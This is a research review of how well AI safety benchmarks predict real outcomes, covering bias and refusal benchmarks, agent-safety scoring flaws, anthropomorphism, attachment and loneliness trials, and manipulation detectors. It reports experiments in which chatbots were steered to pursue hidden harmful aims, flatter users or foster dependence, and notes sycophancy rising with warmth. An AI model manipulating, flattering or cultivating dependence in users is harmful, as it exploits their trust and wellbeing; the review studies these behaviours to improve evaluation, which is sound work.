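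The paper reports that 143 of the 210 benchmarks (68%) test isolated exchanges, in which the model receives one message and gives one reply. For 79%, the main or only result is a pass/fail rate, which counts a mildly rude reply the same as a dangerous one. Only 38% tie their definitions or measures to an established framework, a regulation or a social standard.

### A proxy of a proxy

Yu and colleagues argue that safety scores are a "proxy of a proxy". Developers first use a set of prompts or scenarios to represent an abstract concern, such as unfair treatment of patients, and then summarise the model's behaviour in those scenarios as a number. The score can accurately summarise the replies and still be a poor guide to the original concern if the scenarios don't represent that concern well.

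One of their examples is a question from BBQ, a test of social bias. A doctor tells a story about two patients, one slim and one obese, and the model has to say which of them has had healthy habits recently. A real medical assistant would work with symptoms, test results and a patient's history. A model could decline to guess about the two patients and still blame a real obese patient's knee pain on weight without asking about an injury.

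The same team built a small benchmark to show how much a score could be improved by including information about use. They simulated conversations in which chatbots responded to American teenagers' mental-health problems, and combined ratings of their replies with estimates of how many teenagers seek such advice, which chatbots they use and how severe each problem is. In scenarios about suicide attempts, OpenAI's gpt-5.6-sol and Anthropic's claude-sonnet-5 had the same rate of inadequate replies, 12.5%. But the estimated burden of potential harm was about 14 times as high for the OpenAI model, mainly because the researchers put ChatGPT's share of use at 59% and Claude's at 3%.

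This would help a health agency decide which product to examine first, but it would not help a parent choose between the two, because the difference comes from how many teenagers use each product. The calculation also uses no measurements of teenagers' wellbeing, and Yu and colleagues state that it does not estimate how many people are harmed.

### Comparing benchmarks with one another

Researchers can also compare benchmarks with one another, which is far cheaper than recruiting people. Desai and colleagues ran 56 benchmarks on 53 models without any participants, using about 1,050 hours of computing on high-end chips.

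Their approach draws on two ideas from psychology. Convergent validity is how much a test agrees with other tests of the same concept, and discriminant validity is how much less it agrees with tests of different concepts. In 1959 the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed checking both by measuring several traits with several methods. If a shyness questionnaire agrees more closely with an ambition questionnaire than with observers' ratings of shyness, the answers probably depend more on how people fill in questionnaires than on how shy they are.

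*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), an early large comparison of this kind, tested whether safety benchmarks were measuring general capability. The team combined 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning into one capability score for each of 26 chat models, using principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of tests on which the models differ most. They then correlated the models' ranking on this score with their ranking on each safety benchmark. The correlation was 0.82 for ETHICS, a test of moral judgement in everyday situations, and 0.81 for TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions. A developer could therefore improve on either benchmark by training a larger model and present the result as progress on safety, a practice the team calls safetywashing.

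On a test of sycophancy, by contrast, which measured whether models repeat back the answer a user prefers, the correlation between capability and safety was −0.67, so more capable models tended to be more sycophantic. The models tested are long out of date, and the figure may not hold for current ones. Ren and colleagues also caution that a low correlation with capability does not show that a benchmark is good. A benchmark that assigned scores at random would also have a correlation near zero.

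The correlation between BBQ scores and capability depends on which of the benchmark's questions a developer reports. Some questions, like the one about Maria and John at the gym, lack the information needed to answer them, while others supply it. Ren and colleagues found a correlation of −0.37 for the ambiguous questions and 0.77 for those that include the information. BBQ's creators added the second kind only as a comparison, but Ren and colleagues report that Google DeepMind and other developers have cited results on them as evidence of safety.

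Among the newer models that Desai and colleagues tested, BBQ accuracy had a higher average correlation with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks (a difference of 0.15, 95% interval 0.07 to 0.23). Even so, BBQ was the only bias benchmark reported at the releases of GPT-5 in August 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in February 2026.

### Same label, different rankings

BBQ was one case in a broader analysis. Desai and colleagues labelled each benchmark with the concept it was supposed to measure, such as reasoning, refusal or bias. After dropping eight benchmarks with unreliable rankings, they calculated the correlation between model rankings for each pair of the remaining 48. They then averaged these correlations separately for pairs with the same label and pairs with different labels.

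Benchmarks of the same capability usually gave similar results, but benchmarks of the same safety concept often did not. The average correlation between the safety benchmarks was 0.29 lower, and many pairs of bias or refusal benchmarks had correlations near or below zero, so a model can do well on one bias benchmark and badly on another. The difference between capability and safety benchmarks was larger among models released from October 2024 onwards (0.38) than among earlier ones (0.21), so old, weak models do not explain it.

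How closely two benchmarks agreed depended more on how they were scored than on what they were meant to measure. The researchers used a regression to predict agreement from whether the two benchmarks shared a concept and whether they shared a format (multiple choice, free text matched against a correct answer, or free text marked by an AI judge). The coefficient was 0.275 for a shared format and 0.138 for a shared concept. When the researchers grouped formats only by whether an AI judge marked the answers, the coefficient for a shared format rose to 0.526 and a shared concept no longer predicted closer agreement.

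The same pattern appears in the bias benchmarks, where the gender and race sections of a single benchmark agreed more closely than two separate benchmarks of gender bias did, by an average of 0.72. If gender bias were a stable property of a model, the reverse should be true. This matters for benchmarks that use AI judges, such as DarkBench and ImpactBench, because if one for flattery agreed with another for manipulation, the shared format might be the reason.

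Well-built benchmarks can still agree only weakly. Desai and colleagues compare safety concepts with the Apgar score, which doctors use to assess newborn babies. The score adds up five signs, including heart rate and muscle tone, each of which is useful even if it correlates weakly with the others. "Bias" may likewise cover several separate problems, and what counts as safe can depend on the task and the user. The study included only single-turn benchmarks with automated scoring, so its results may not carry over to tests of long conversations.

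In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) looked for separate problems within one benchmark, Stanford University's HELM Safety leaderboard. It includes four sets of prompts that test whether models refuse harmful requests. The average pass rate was between 92% and 94% on three of them, which left little to distinguish the models, and 67% on the fourth, HarmBench.

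The researchers tested whether a single tendency to refuse could explain which of 398 HarmBench prompts each of 81 AI models passed. They used item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing that estimates the difficulty of each question and the ability of each test-taker. They hid a fifth of the results and tried to predict them from the rest. Predictions were clearly better when they allowed each model three tendencies: one for direct requests, one for requests embedded in a longer context and one for requests to reproduce copyrighted text. The copyright tendency differed most from the other two, probably because reciting a song depends largely on whether the model memorised it in training. Even without the copyright prompts, two tendencies predicted the results slightly better than one.

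Using a single score also affected comparisons between companies. When Stewart and colleagues matched OpenAI and Anthropic models on overall tendency to refuse, the two groups still differed on 13 prompts. When they matched the models separately for each type of request, only one difference remained. Most of the apparent differences may therefore have come from combining different behaviours into one score, although the researchers could not rule out real differences between the companies. AI judges decided which replies passed, so another scoring method might change the pattern.

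### When the scoring rule rewards the wrong thing

Simple arithmetic can also make a benchmark's ranking misleading. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examined four safety benchmarks for AI agents, which are models that act through tools such as email or a web browser. In one of them, R-Judge, a model reads 571 records of what an agent did and classifies each as safe or unsafe.

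R-Judge's main score is F1, which combines precision (the share of "unsafe" verdicts that are correct) with recall (the share of unsafe records that the model catches):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

In this set, 52.7% of the records are unsafe. A program that always answers "unsafe" therefore has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.527, which gives it an F1 of 0.690. Five of the 21 models tested scored lower, between 0.30 and 0.57, although all five could distinguish safe from unsafe records to some degree. A company that chose a monitoring system by F1 could therefore prefer a program that flags every record to a model that can partly tell them apart. Balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates on safe and unsafe records, would give the program that flags everything only 0.5.

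The benchmarks also ranked models differently. Of the 18 models that completed three of the four benchmarks, Llama 3.1 8B had the best safety score on AgentHarm, which tests whether an agent will carry out harmful tasks. On R-Judge, the same model labelled 96% of the harmless records as unsafe. AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, so a weak model can score well because it is unable to complete the tasks.

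Among the first seven models tested, those that scored as safer on AgentHarm tended to be worse at recognising harmless records in R-Judge, with a correlation of −0.64. With 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. About a quarter of random groups of seven drawn from the 18 gave a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative, so the first result may have been chance.

Wang and colleagues then compared the benchmarks with outside measures, adjusting for the models' general knowledge. The strongest correlation, 0.72 (95% interval 0.17 to 0.97), was between AgentHarm and a test of whether models resist prompts designed to get around their safeguards. Both tests measure compliance with harmful requests, so this is evidence of convergent validity. Wang and colleagues found no clear relation between any of the safety scores and success at customer-service tasks, but their sample was small enough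 to miss a substantial one. All the outside measures were themselves automated tests, and they describe these as stand-ins that do not measure real-world harm.

### Agreement is not prediction

Suppose two manipulation benchmarks rank models similarly, with a correlation of 0.80, and a trial finds that scores on one correlate at 0.50 with how far users' beliefs shift. It is tempting to assume that the other benchmark must predict belief shifts about as well. If two measures correlate at *a*, and one of them correlates with an outcome at *b*, the other's correlation with the outcome can lie anywhere in this range:

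ab ± √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

With *a* = 0.80 and *b* = 0.50, this is 0.40 ± 0.52, or from −0.12 to 0.92. The untested benchmark could predict the outcome very well or have a weak negative correlation with it, so agreement between the benchmarks doesn't show that both predict the outcome. Agreement is even weaker evidence if neither benchmark has been compared with people, because both might be measuring the same AI judge's preferences.

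Benchmarks also don't have to agree with each other to predict an outcome. Suppose chatbots lead customers to make bad savings decisions in two equally important and unrelated ways, by giving them false information and by flattering their existing plans. A benchmark of accuracy and a benchmark of flattery would then be uncorrelated. If the two behaviours together fully determined the outcome, each benchmark would still have a correlation of 0.71 with it, ignoring its sign. Discarding either benchmark because it disagreed with the other would leave half of the variation in the outcome unexplained.

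Disagreement between two benchmarks limits how well both can predict the same outcome. If each correlates with the outcome at *r*, their correlation with each other must be at least 2*r*² − 1, which is 0.62 when *r* = 0.90. Two uncorrelated bias benchmarks therefore cannot both have a 0.90 correlation with the same harm, although one of them might. Researchers would have to measure the harm to find out whether either does.

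### What benchmark developers know about use

People who build safety benchmarks often do not know what happens to their benchmarks after publication. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Between Rigor and Reality*, interviewed five developers from universities and companies between November 2025 and January 2026. The developers' benchmarks covered subjects such as mental health, bias, toxicity and human wellbeing. The sample is very small and came largely from the researchers' professional networks, so it cannot show how common the developers' views are.

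The benchmark developers wanted benchmarks to measure progress, compare models across the industry and hold companies to account, but they were unsure whether anyone used their own benchmarks for these purposes, or at all. One had put a benchmark online and presented it at a conference, but never learned whether other developers had adopted it. Another thought companies published safety benchmarks partly for public relations, and a third worried that good scores could give model developers a false sense of safety.

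The participants who worked in industry did not use published benchmarks to evaluate their own deployed systems. They relied on internal tests, deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave, logs of real conversations and user feedback. They updated these evaluations constantly.

All five recognised threats to external validity. One said that bad advice about weight-loss drugs such as Ozempic had recently become common online, so an older set of harmful prompts would miss it. Others expected the meaning of "safe" to vary between communities and to change as people grew used to AI. But they were more concerned that models would train on published prompts, or that every model would soon score near the top. Only one regularly updated a benchmark and gave each new set of prompts an estimated expiry date. The other four had not updated theirs since publication and had no plans to.

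The reasons included a lack of time, money and feedback. One developer had planned to keep improving a benchmark but lost the incentive after hearing nothing about its use. Li and colleagues suggest that a body such as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology could collect this information and pass it to developers. For now, chatbot companies keep private most of the conversation logs and user feedback that could show whether a score still matches real use.

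## Human-like behaviour, attachment and loneliness

AnthroBench is one of the clearest cases of a benchmark whose developers also tested it on people. *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues, 2025) describes the benchmark, which was designed to measure how often chatbots behave in ways that lead users to anthropomorphise them (attribute human qualities to them). Its developers worry that users who see a chatbot as human-like may overestimate what it can do, share private information with it or become open to undue influence. Their experiment measured how human-like a chatbot seemed to its users. Other researchers have measured possible effects of that impression, including trust, attachment and loneliness.

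### How AnthroBench works

The benchmark covers 14 behaviours in four groups:

- **Personhood:** claiming to be sentient, to have a personal history or to have personal relationships, and using first-person pronouns.
- **Internal states:** claiming desires, emotions or agency.
- **Embodiment:** claiming to have a body, to move or to perceive through the senses.
- **Relationship-building:** showing empathy, validating the user's feelings or opinions, relating to the user's experiences, and referring to a friendship or romance with the user.

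The team wrote 120 opening questions, such as one about the chatbot's favourite childhood activity. They adapted each to eight scenarios, from planning a trip to recovering from burnout, which gave 960 openings. From each opening, Gemini 1.5 Pro simulated the user in a five-turn conversation with each of four systems: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Mistral Large and Gemini 1.5 Pro itself. Each system produced 4,800 replies.

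A program counted the pronouns, and three AI judges from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI looked for the other 13 behaviours. Each judge checked every reply three times for each behaviour, and its most frequent verdict became its vote. A behaviour counted as present if at least two judges voted for it.

All four systems had similar profiles, with frequent relationship-building and few claims to have a body. Validation and first-person pronouns appeared in more than half of each system's replies. For nine of the 14 behaviours, at least half of the first appearances came after the opening exchange, so a test of single replies would have missed those appearances.

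Ibrahim and colleagues also asked 37 people to label 924 exchanges, with three people labelling each one. For most behaviours, the AI judges agreed with people about as often as people agreed with one another. But people's labels for empathy matched only 56% of the time, and Krippendorff's alpha, on which 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.11. Alpha was 0.62 for claims to a personal history, which are much easier to recognise. The AI judges' combined labels had a weighted precision of 0.64 for empathy and 0.91 for personal history. The benchmark is therefore least reliable on some of the relationship-building behaviours that dominate its results.

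### The test on people

Ibrahim and colleagues ran a known-groups test to find out whether the scored behaviours affect users. They randomly assigned 1,101 people to one of two versions of Gemini 1.5 Pro, one instructed to show many of the 14 behaviours and the other to show few. The two versions' AnthroBench scores differed in every category. Participants talked to their version for 10 to 20 minutes about one of the benchmark's scenarios.

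They then rated it on four five-point scales: fake to natural, machine-like to human-like, unconscious to conscious, and artificial to lifelike. The high version averaged 4.0 and the low version 3.25. The paper describes this as 14.9% higher, which matches the difference divided by the scale's five points. The increase is about 23% relative to the low version's average.

The rank-biserial correlation, which measures how far two groups overlap, was 0.411. This means that if we paired people at random, one from each group, the person who used the high version would have given the higher rating in about 71% of pairs, counting ties as half. The difference is clear, but many people who used the low version still rated it as more human-like than some users of the high version rated theirs.

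The second, less direct measure used short paragraphs in which participants described the chatbot. A language model estimated how naturally a human pronoun would fit in place of each mention of the chatbot, compared with a non-human one. In the median description, a human pronoun was four times as likely as a non-human one in the high group and three times as likely in the low group, but the groups overlapped almost completely. If the analysis included all 1,101 descriptions, the reported test statistic implies that, in pairs with one description from each group, the high group's was more humanising only about 52% of the time. A difference that small would not reach the statistical significance the paper reports, so the analysis may have left some descriptions out.

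The questionnaire results are good evidence that the scored behaviours together make a chatbot seem more human, but they don't show which behaviours matter, because the instructions changed all of them at once. The high version was instructed to act as if it were sentient and had a body, and to agree to go for a run if the user suggested it. The low version was instructed not to use "I" or express empathy. Claims of consciousness might account for most of the effect or very little.

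Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that systems with high scores on AnthroBench seem more human-like to people. Their experiment supports this for two extreme versions of one model. The four commercial systems had much more similar profiles, and participants did not talk to three of them. It is still unknown whether the smaller differences between those systems would change how human-like they seem.

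### From seeming human to being trusted

Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025), in *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, asked which features of a chatbot people notice. In their first study, 1,100 people in ten countries talked to GPT-4o for about four minutes. The researchers had instructed the model not to pretend to be human, yet 68% of participants rated it as somewhat or completely human-like.

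When participants explained what had made the chatbot seem human or not, 32% mentioned the flow of the conversation, 24% how well it understood their perspective and 23% the speed of its replies. Only 5.5% mentioned empathy, and fewer than 0.5% mentioned consciousness. AnthroBench scores the content of replies but not their speed or flow, so of two chatbots with the same score, one could still seem much more human than the other. People may not know what influences them, so the low figure for empathy does not show that it has little effect.

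The second study randomly assigned 2,400 people in six countries to versions of the chatbot that differed in design, sociability or both. The human-like design had a name, a human emoji, informal language and variable response times. The sociable version was warm and empathetic and asked follow-up questions. Compared with a chatbot that had neither, design alone raised ratings of human-likeness by 0.20 points on a five-point scale, sociability alone by 0.18 and the two together by 0.39. Much of the effect therefore came from features that a benchmark of transcripts would not record.

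Schimmelpfennig and colleagues measured trust with a questionnaire and a game in which participants could gain or lose real money by trusting the other player. The more human-like chatbot did not increase trust everywhere, and features that increased trust in one country could reduce it in another. A company using AnthroBench scores to estimate how much its customers would trust a chatbot would need separate evidence for each market.

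### Attachment over four weeks

The trial by Kirk and colleagues comes close to testing a benchmark of companion behaviour against human outcomes, because it places 100 models on the same scale as the five versions that participants used. Its definition of relationship-seeking includes simulated emotion, claims of lived experience and signs of interest in the user, and so overlaps with the behaviours that AnthroBench measures.

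Participants talked to their version about either personal matters or British politics, and rated their attachment on 100-point scales at the end of each week. Averaged over the month, people with the relationship-seeking versions scored 10 points higher than people with the colder versions on feeling understood and 6 points higher on sadness that the week's conversations were over. The groups differed by less than 3 points on both reliance on the chatbot and comfort with sharing personal information.

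Attachment peaked at a moderate strength of steering, but ratings of how warm, sociable and human-like the chatbot seemed kept rising as steering got stronger. A benchmark could therefore accurately predict which chatbot seems most sociable and human-like without predicting which one people will become most attached to.

Kirk and colleagues also measured attachment through behaviour. At the end of the month, participants could finish immediately or spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot. The 44% who said goodbye had reported much more sadness about the conversations ending. However, the relationship-seeking versions did not get significantly more goodbyes on average than the colder ones, partly because many people said goodbye to the coldest version. The questionnaire and behavioural results therefore differ on whether warmth increases attachment.

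The change over time may matter more than the averages. Sadness at parting rose during the month, while the feeling of being understood fell. The researchers found that 23% of participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less, which they regard as a possible early sign of dependence. They estimate that for every 23 people who use a relationship-seeking version instead of a colder one, one more will show this pattern. When the conversations are also personal rather than political, the estimate is one in 11.

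Yet relationship-seeking had no measurable effect on wellbeing. The researchers combined questionnaires on depression, anxiety, loneliness, wellbeing and social contact into two scores, one for emotional and one for social health. The difference in emotional health between the warmer and colder versions was 0.00 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from −0.05 to 0.05. For social health it was 0.04 (−0.02 to 0.10). These intervals rule out all but very small average effects over four weeks of short daily conversations. They do not rule out serious harm to a few vulnerable people, which an average over the general population would hide.

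A relationship-seeking score could therefore help to predict attachment, if the analysis allows for the peak, but average wellbeing hardly differed in this trial, so there was little for the score to predict. The link with attachment may also partly reflect sycophancy. The model's score on sycophancy tests rose from 37% to 89% as the researchers increased the steering from its lowest to its highest tested setting. The trial used a narrower range, but its warmer chatbots probably also flattered people more.

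### Loneliness and emotional dependence

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in which MIT Media Lab and OpenAI asked participants to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Of the 2,539 people they recruited, 981 completed the study.

The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of nine conditions, which combined a mode (text, neutral voice or engaging voice) with a type of topic (personal, non-personal or the participant's choice). Questionnaires measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use, which means compulsive use with harmful consequences.

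On average, participants ended the month slightly less lonely but socialised slightly less. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so the season or another outside influence could have caused both changes.

The comparisons between conditions are more informative. The researchers also used AI classifiers to label each message for behaviours such as empathy and validation, both of which AnthroBench scores. This makes it possible to set the chatbot's behaviour beside its users' outcomes:

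| | Text | Neutral voice | Engaging voice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies showing empathy | 47% | 29% | 43% |
| Replies validating the user's feelings | 15% | 9% | 11% |
| Loneliness compared with text (scale of 1 to 4) | – | −0.04 | −0.03 |
| Emotional dependence compared with text (scale of 1 to 5) | – | −0.07 | −0.11 |

The text chatbot was the most empathetic and validating, and its users ended up slightly lonelier and more dependent than those who used either voice chatbot. That fits the concern that such behaviour encourages dependence. But the engaging voice was much more empathetic than the neutral one, and its users were no more dependent than the neutral voice's users. Three conditions are too few to establish a pattern, and text differs from speech in many other ways. For example, typing is more private, which may be why people disclosed more in text.

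The outcome figures also adjust for how long people used the chatbot. Participants chose to spend 6.2 minutes a day with the engaging voice, 5.6 with the neutral voice and 4.4 with text. If the engaging voice affects people partly by keeping them talking, the adjustment removes part of its effect. The advantages of voice shrank or disappeared among heavier users.

Time spent was more consistently related to the outcomes than any design feature. People who used the chatbot more were lonelier, socialised less and were more dependent on it at the end, even after adjustment for their starting levels. But the researchers did not assign how long people used it, so something else could explain both the heavy use and the loneliness. The relation is also weak. The correlation between time spent and change in socialising was −0.22, which accounts for about 5% of the variation.

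*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) included the comparison group that the ChatGPT trial lacked. The researchers randomly assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for three weeks either chatting with Replika, a companion chatbot, or playing word games. Overall, Replika had no significant effect on loneliness or social health. With only about 90 people in each group, the trial could easily have missed a modest effect.

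Participants who saw Replika as more human-like also reported that it had more impact on their relationships with family and friends. Guingrich and Graziano suggest that people who want social connection anthropomorphise the chatbot more, which increases its effect on their social lives. This would be the link between perception and outcome that AnthroBench's test did not establish. However, they did not vary how human-like Replika seemed, and people who are enthusiastic about a chatbot may give high ratings on both questions. Their main measure of impact also counted help and harm equally, so a high score does not mean anyone's relationships suffered.

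### Classifiers of emotional conversation

OpenAI and MIT Media Lab also examined whether automated scores of conversations track how people feel. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) built 25 classifiers that use a language model to detect emotional cues. Some cover the user's behaviour, such as whether they seek support or show distress when the chatbot is unavailable. Others cover the chatbot's behaviour, such as whether it calls the user by a pet name.

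The classifiers' results partly match users' reports about themselves. Phang and colleagues compared the results with survey answers from about 400 people, mostly English-speaking heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode. Those who considered ChatGPT a friend had more conversations with signs of affection, loneliness or a need for support. This is evidence of concurrent validity, but it only compares what people wrote to a chatbot with what they said about the same chatbot, and it does not show that emotional conversations made anyone lonelier.

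In the four-week trial, participants who were lonelier at the start had more emotional conversations, and so did heavy users, who became more dependent on average. The classifiers may therefore detect existing loneliness as well as the chatbot's effects. They are also more likely to flag long conversations, because a single emotional message is enough to flag the whole conversation. Phang and colleagues adjusted for this in a separate analysis.

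People who want emotional conversations apparently tend to choose voice, so usage data alone can mislead about whether voice makes people more emotional. In a sample of almost 400,000 real ChatGPT conversations, most emotional cues were three to ten times as common in voice as in text. In the trial, where people could not choose between them, voice conversations were no more emotional than text conversations, and on several measures text conversations were more emotional.

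Phang and colleagues consider the classifiers useful signals of wellbeing, but acknowledge that their findings do not clearly link particular chatbot features to the harms people fear. For example, the engaging voice showed more emotional cues than the neutral voice, but its users did not clearly show more emotional cues in response.

Emotional use is also very uneven across users. Among about 6,000 heavy users, most rarely or never triggered most of the classifiers, while a small number triggered some of them in more than half of their conversations. A benchmark that averages over typical simulated users could miss effects on this small group, who may be most at risk.

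### Chatbots that remember

Many chatbots now remember earlier conversations, and people might grow closer to a chatbot that has information about them. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Tailored to you*, using data from 992 people who discussed relationship problems with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One version remembered previous sessions, another had a summary of a detailed questionnaire the participant had filled in, and a third had no personal information.

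Participants rated both personalised versions as much more personalised than the third, by 0.67 and 0.79 standard deviations, but did not feel closer to them. Closeness grew by about 0.15 points per session with all three versions, and average closeness was almost identical, at 4.18 with memory, 4.22 with the questionnaire and 4.16 with neither. Because the versions clearly differed in personalisation, as intended, this is fairly strong evidence against using a personalisation score to predict closeness, at least over five days.

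Kirk and colleagues also varied whether the chatbot had memory and found similar results over four weeks. Memory made the chatbot seem slightly more like a friend but did not affect how engaging people found it or their emotional and social health. The warmer versions seemed more personalised even to people whose chatbot had no memory, so users may mistake warmth for personalisation.

Personalisation did affect some behaviour. Akbulut and colleagues counted personal disclosures in the transcripts and found that disclosures increased faster with the version that had a memory. Participants did not report sharing more, so a study that relied on questionnaires would have missed the increase. To test for over-reliance, the researchers had the chatbot suggest new uses for a household object, some of which were impossible. People with the personalised versions accepted no more of the impossible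 suggestions than other participants did.

One result shows how difficult it is to change one feature of a chatbot without changing others. After the first session, people with either personalised version were less willing to take the chatbot's advice. But the version with a memory had no earlier sessions to draw on, so it differed from the unpersonalised version only in its instructions to personalise. Those instructions may have affected its advice in some other way.

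The study also measured how comfortable participants felt asking other people for advice. After five days, those who had used the version with a memory or the one without personal information had become less comfortable asking acquaintances, friends and experts. The group whose chatbot had the questionnaire summary did not show the same decline. The researchers suggest that drawing on a large file of personal data may make a chatbot seem more like a machine and less like a substitute for a friend, but they did not test this explanation. Akbulut and colleagues relate the decline in the other two groups to a longer experiment in which talking to sycophantic chatbots lowered people's satisfaction with human company. Their own study had no group without a chatbot, so it cannot show how much of the decline came from talking to one.

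## Manipulative language and belief change

Chatbots can change what people believe, and many benchmarks test for signs that they do so by unfair means. A typical benchmark uses a language model to check transcripts for guilt-tripping, false urgency, deception or similar tactics. In two large experiments, the amount of manipulative language a chatbot used was a poor predictor of how much people's beliefs changed.

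### Persuasion, manipulation and harm

Persuasion is any attempt to change what a person believes or does. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, by researchers at Google DeepMind, defines manipulation as persuasion that bypasses a person's ability to reason, for example by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting facts. A bank's chatbot that recommends a savings account by comparing interest rates is persuading rationally, because the customer can check the comparison and reject it. If the chatbot falsely adds that the offer ends tonight, it is manipulating the customer.

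Shen and colleagues put more weight on whether the influence is hidden. In their account, a manipulator pursues an aim that the other person has not agreed to and has no reason to suspect. A chatbot could therefore manipulate customers with accurate facts if it chose those facts to serve a sponsor it never mentioned. The hidden aim could even benefit the user, and they treat whether such manipulation is wrong as a separate question. The two definitions require different tests. An AI judge can look for false urgency in a transcript, but the sponsor may appear only in the system prompt, which the judge never sees.

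The Google DeepMind team also distinguishes two kinds of harm. Process harm is the wrong done to a person by undermining their reasoning, whether or not the manipulation works. Outcome harm occurs if the manipulation works and leaves the person with a belief or decision that goes against their interests. The team estimates process harm by propensity, the share of replies that contain at least one of eight manipulative cues. It estimates outcome harm by efficacy, which compares how often people change their beliefs or actions after talking to the model and after reading flip cards on a screen. Efficacy is a rough measure of harm because it also counts people who responded to a good argument or whose new belief does them no damage.

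### Hidden aims in everyday advice

In Shen and colleagues' experiment, people asked one of six versions of GPT-4o for everyday advice and rated a related belief before and after. They also described their personality, values and goals in a questionnaire.

Four of the six versions of the chatbot had a hidden aim, harmful in two and "prosocial" in the other two. With a lonely user, for example, a harmful aim might be to make the person depend on the chatbot, and a prosocial one to encourage healthy ways of coping. One version of each kind used the questionnaire to tailor its arguments. The last two versions had no hidden aim and laid out pros and cons, one with the questionnaire and one without.

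Before each reply, the software gave the manipulative versions of the model three tactics, chosen at random from a list that included guilt, flattery, scarcity and appeals to authority. The model could use one or none.

People whose chatbot had a hidden harmful aim had about twice the odds of moving towards the harmful belief as people whose chatbot did not. Human raters scored only 17 conversations, but they could tell the versions apart. On a five-point scale of how strongly the chatbot pursued a hidden aim, the manipulative versions averaged 4.54 and the neutral ones 1.42.

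The researchers then had GPT-4o read all 1,035 transcripts, using prompts from published frameworks for detecting manipulation, deception and unethical persuasion. They correlated each result with the size of the person's belief shift, ignoring its direction:

| What the prompt measures | Scale | Correlation with size of shift |
|---|---|---|
| Overall persuasiveness (PersuSafety) | 1 to 5 | 0.137 |
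| Any unethical strategy (PersuSafety) | Yes or no | −0.023 |
| Truthfulness | 1 to 5 | 0.004 |
| Authenticity | 1 to 5 | −0.049 |
| Fairness | 1 to 5 | 0.018 |
| Average of the previous three | 1 to 5 | −0.021 |
| Deception (AI-LieDar) | −1, 0 or 1 | 0.007 |
| Manipulation in court (CLAIM) | Yes or no | 0.039 |
| Mental manipulation (MentalManip) | Yes or no | −0.022 |

Only the first correlation was statistically significant, and it comes from a prompt to rate how persuasive the chatbot was, rather than how manipulative. This rating accounts for only about 2% of the variation in the size of the shifts. With 1,035 conversations, a 95% interval extends about 0.06 either side of each correlation, so the other eight measures are unlikely to have a positive correlation above about 0.10 in this setting.

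Finding manipulative language is a task in its own right, and a detector may do it well without predicting how that language affects the reader. Shen and colleagues do not conclude that the detectors are useless.

### Was it a fair test of the detectors?

The choice of outcome may have put the detectors at a disadvantage, because it measured the size of a belief shift but not its direction. Suppose a chatbot covertly promotes risky investments, and one user becomes 20 points more favourable to them while another becomes 20 points more cautious. Both count as a shift of 20, although the manipulation succeeded with the first user and backfired with the second. A better outcome would be movement towards the chatbot's hidden aim. The researchers did find a correlation of 0.095 between the persuasiveness rating and the signed shift, where a positive shift means that the person came to agree more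 with the belief statement. But the signed shift doesn't measure movement towards the hidden aim either, because the prosocial versions often had reason to push people away from the statement.

The measured shift also includes random changes in how people use the slider. This noise weakens correlations, but it probably does not explain results so close to zero. Even if half the variation in the outcome were noise, an observed correlation of 0.10 would imply a true correlation of only about 0.14.

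The frameworks were developed for other kinds of conversation. MentalManip uses film dialogue, and CLAIM uses several cooperating AI agents to analyse courtroom transcripts. Shen and colleagues took prompts from this work and ran them through GPT-4o on conversations about careers and savings. The original systems or a different judge might have done better. An AI judge gave the manipulative versions an average of 2.17 out of 5 for how strongly they pursued their hidden aims, less than half the human raters' average, so it may have missed much of what people could see.

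The main experiment also used only one model, GPT-4o, to persuade people, so the detectors had to pick out differences between conversations with the same model. These may be subtler than the differences between a manipulative product and an honest one. The researchers repeated the experiment with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 115 people, and the average shift was almost the same (15.8 points, compared with 15.7). This suggests that the size of the effect is not peculiar to GPT-4o, but two models are too few to show whether a manipulation score would rank a dozen correctly.

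### Predicting the change itself

Shen and colleagues also gave four language models each person's transcript, belief statement and first rating, and asked them to predict the final rating. The correlation between the predicted shift (the predicted final rating minus the first rating) and the real shift ranged from 0.38 for DeepSeek V3.1 to 0.46 for GPT-4o. The researchers contrast this with the near-zero correlations of the detectors.

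The comparison is uneven because the predictions were compared with signed shifts, while most of the detector results were compared with absolute shifts. The models also had each person's first rating, which the detectors lacked. That rating alone can predict some of the change, without the conversation. A person who starts at 95 can rise by only 5 points but can fall by 95, and people whose first rating is unusually high or low by chance tend to give a more typical one the second time (regression to the mean).

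A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. If the first and second ratings have the same standard deviation, *s*, and the shifts have a standard deviation of *d*, the correlation between the first rating and the shift is −*d*/2*s*. In this experiment *d* was about 22 points. If *s* were 28, which is close to the standard deviation of ratings spread evenly over the whole scale, the correlation would be −22/56, or −0.39. A simple rule that high ratings fall and low ones rise would then produce predictions that correlate with the real shifts at 0.39, within the range that the language models achieved. The value of 28 is an assumption, but the example shows why the models need to outperform a rule that uses only the first rating before anyone can credit them with understanding the conversation.

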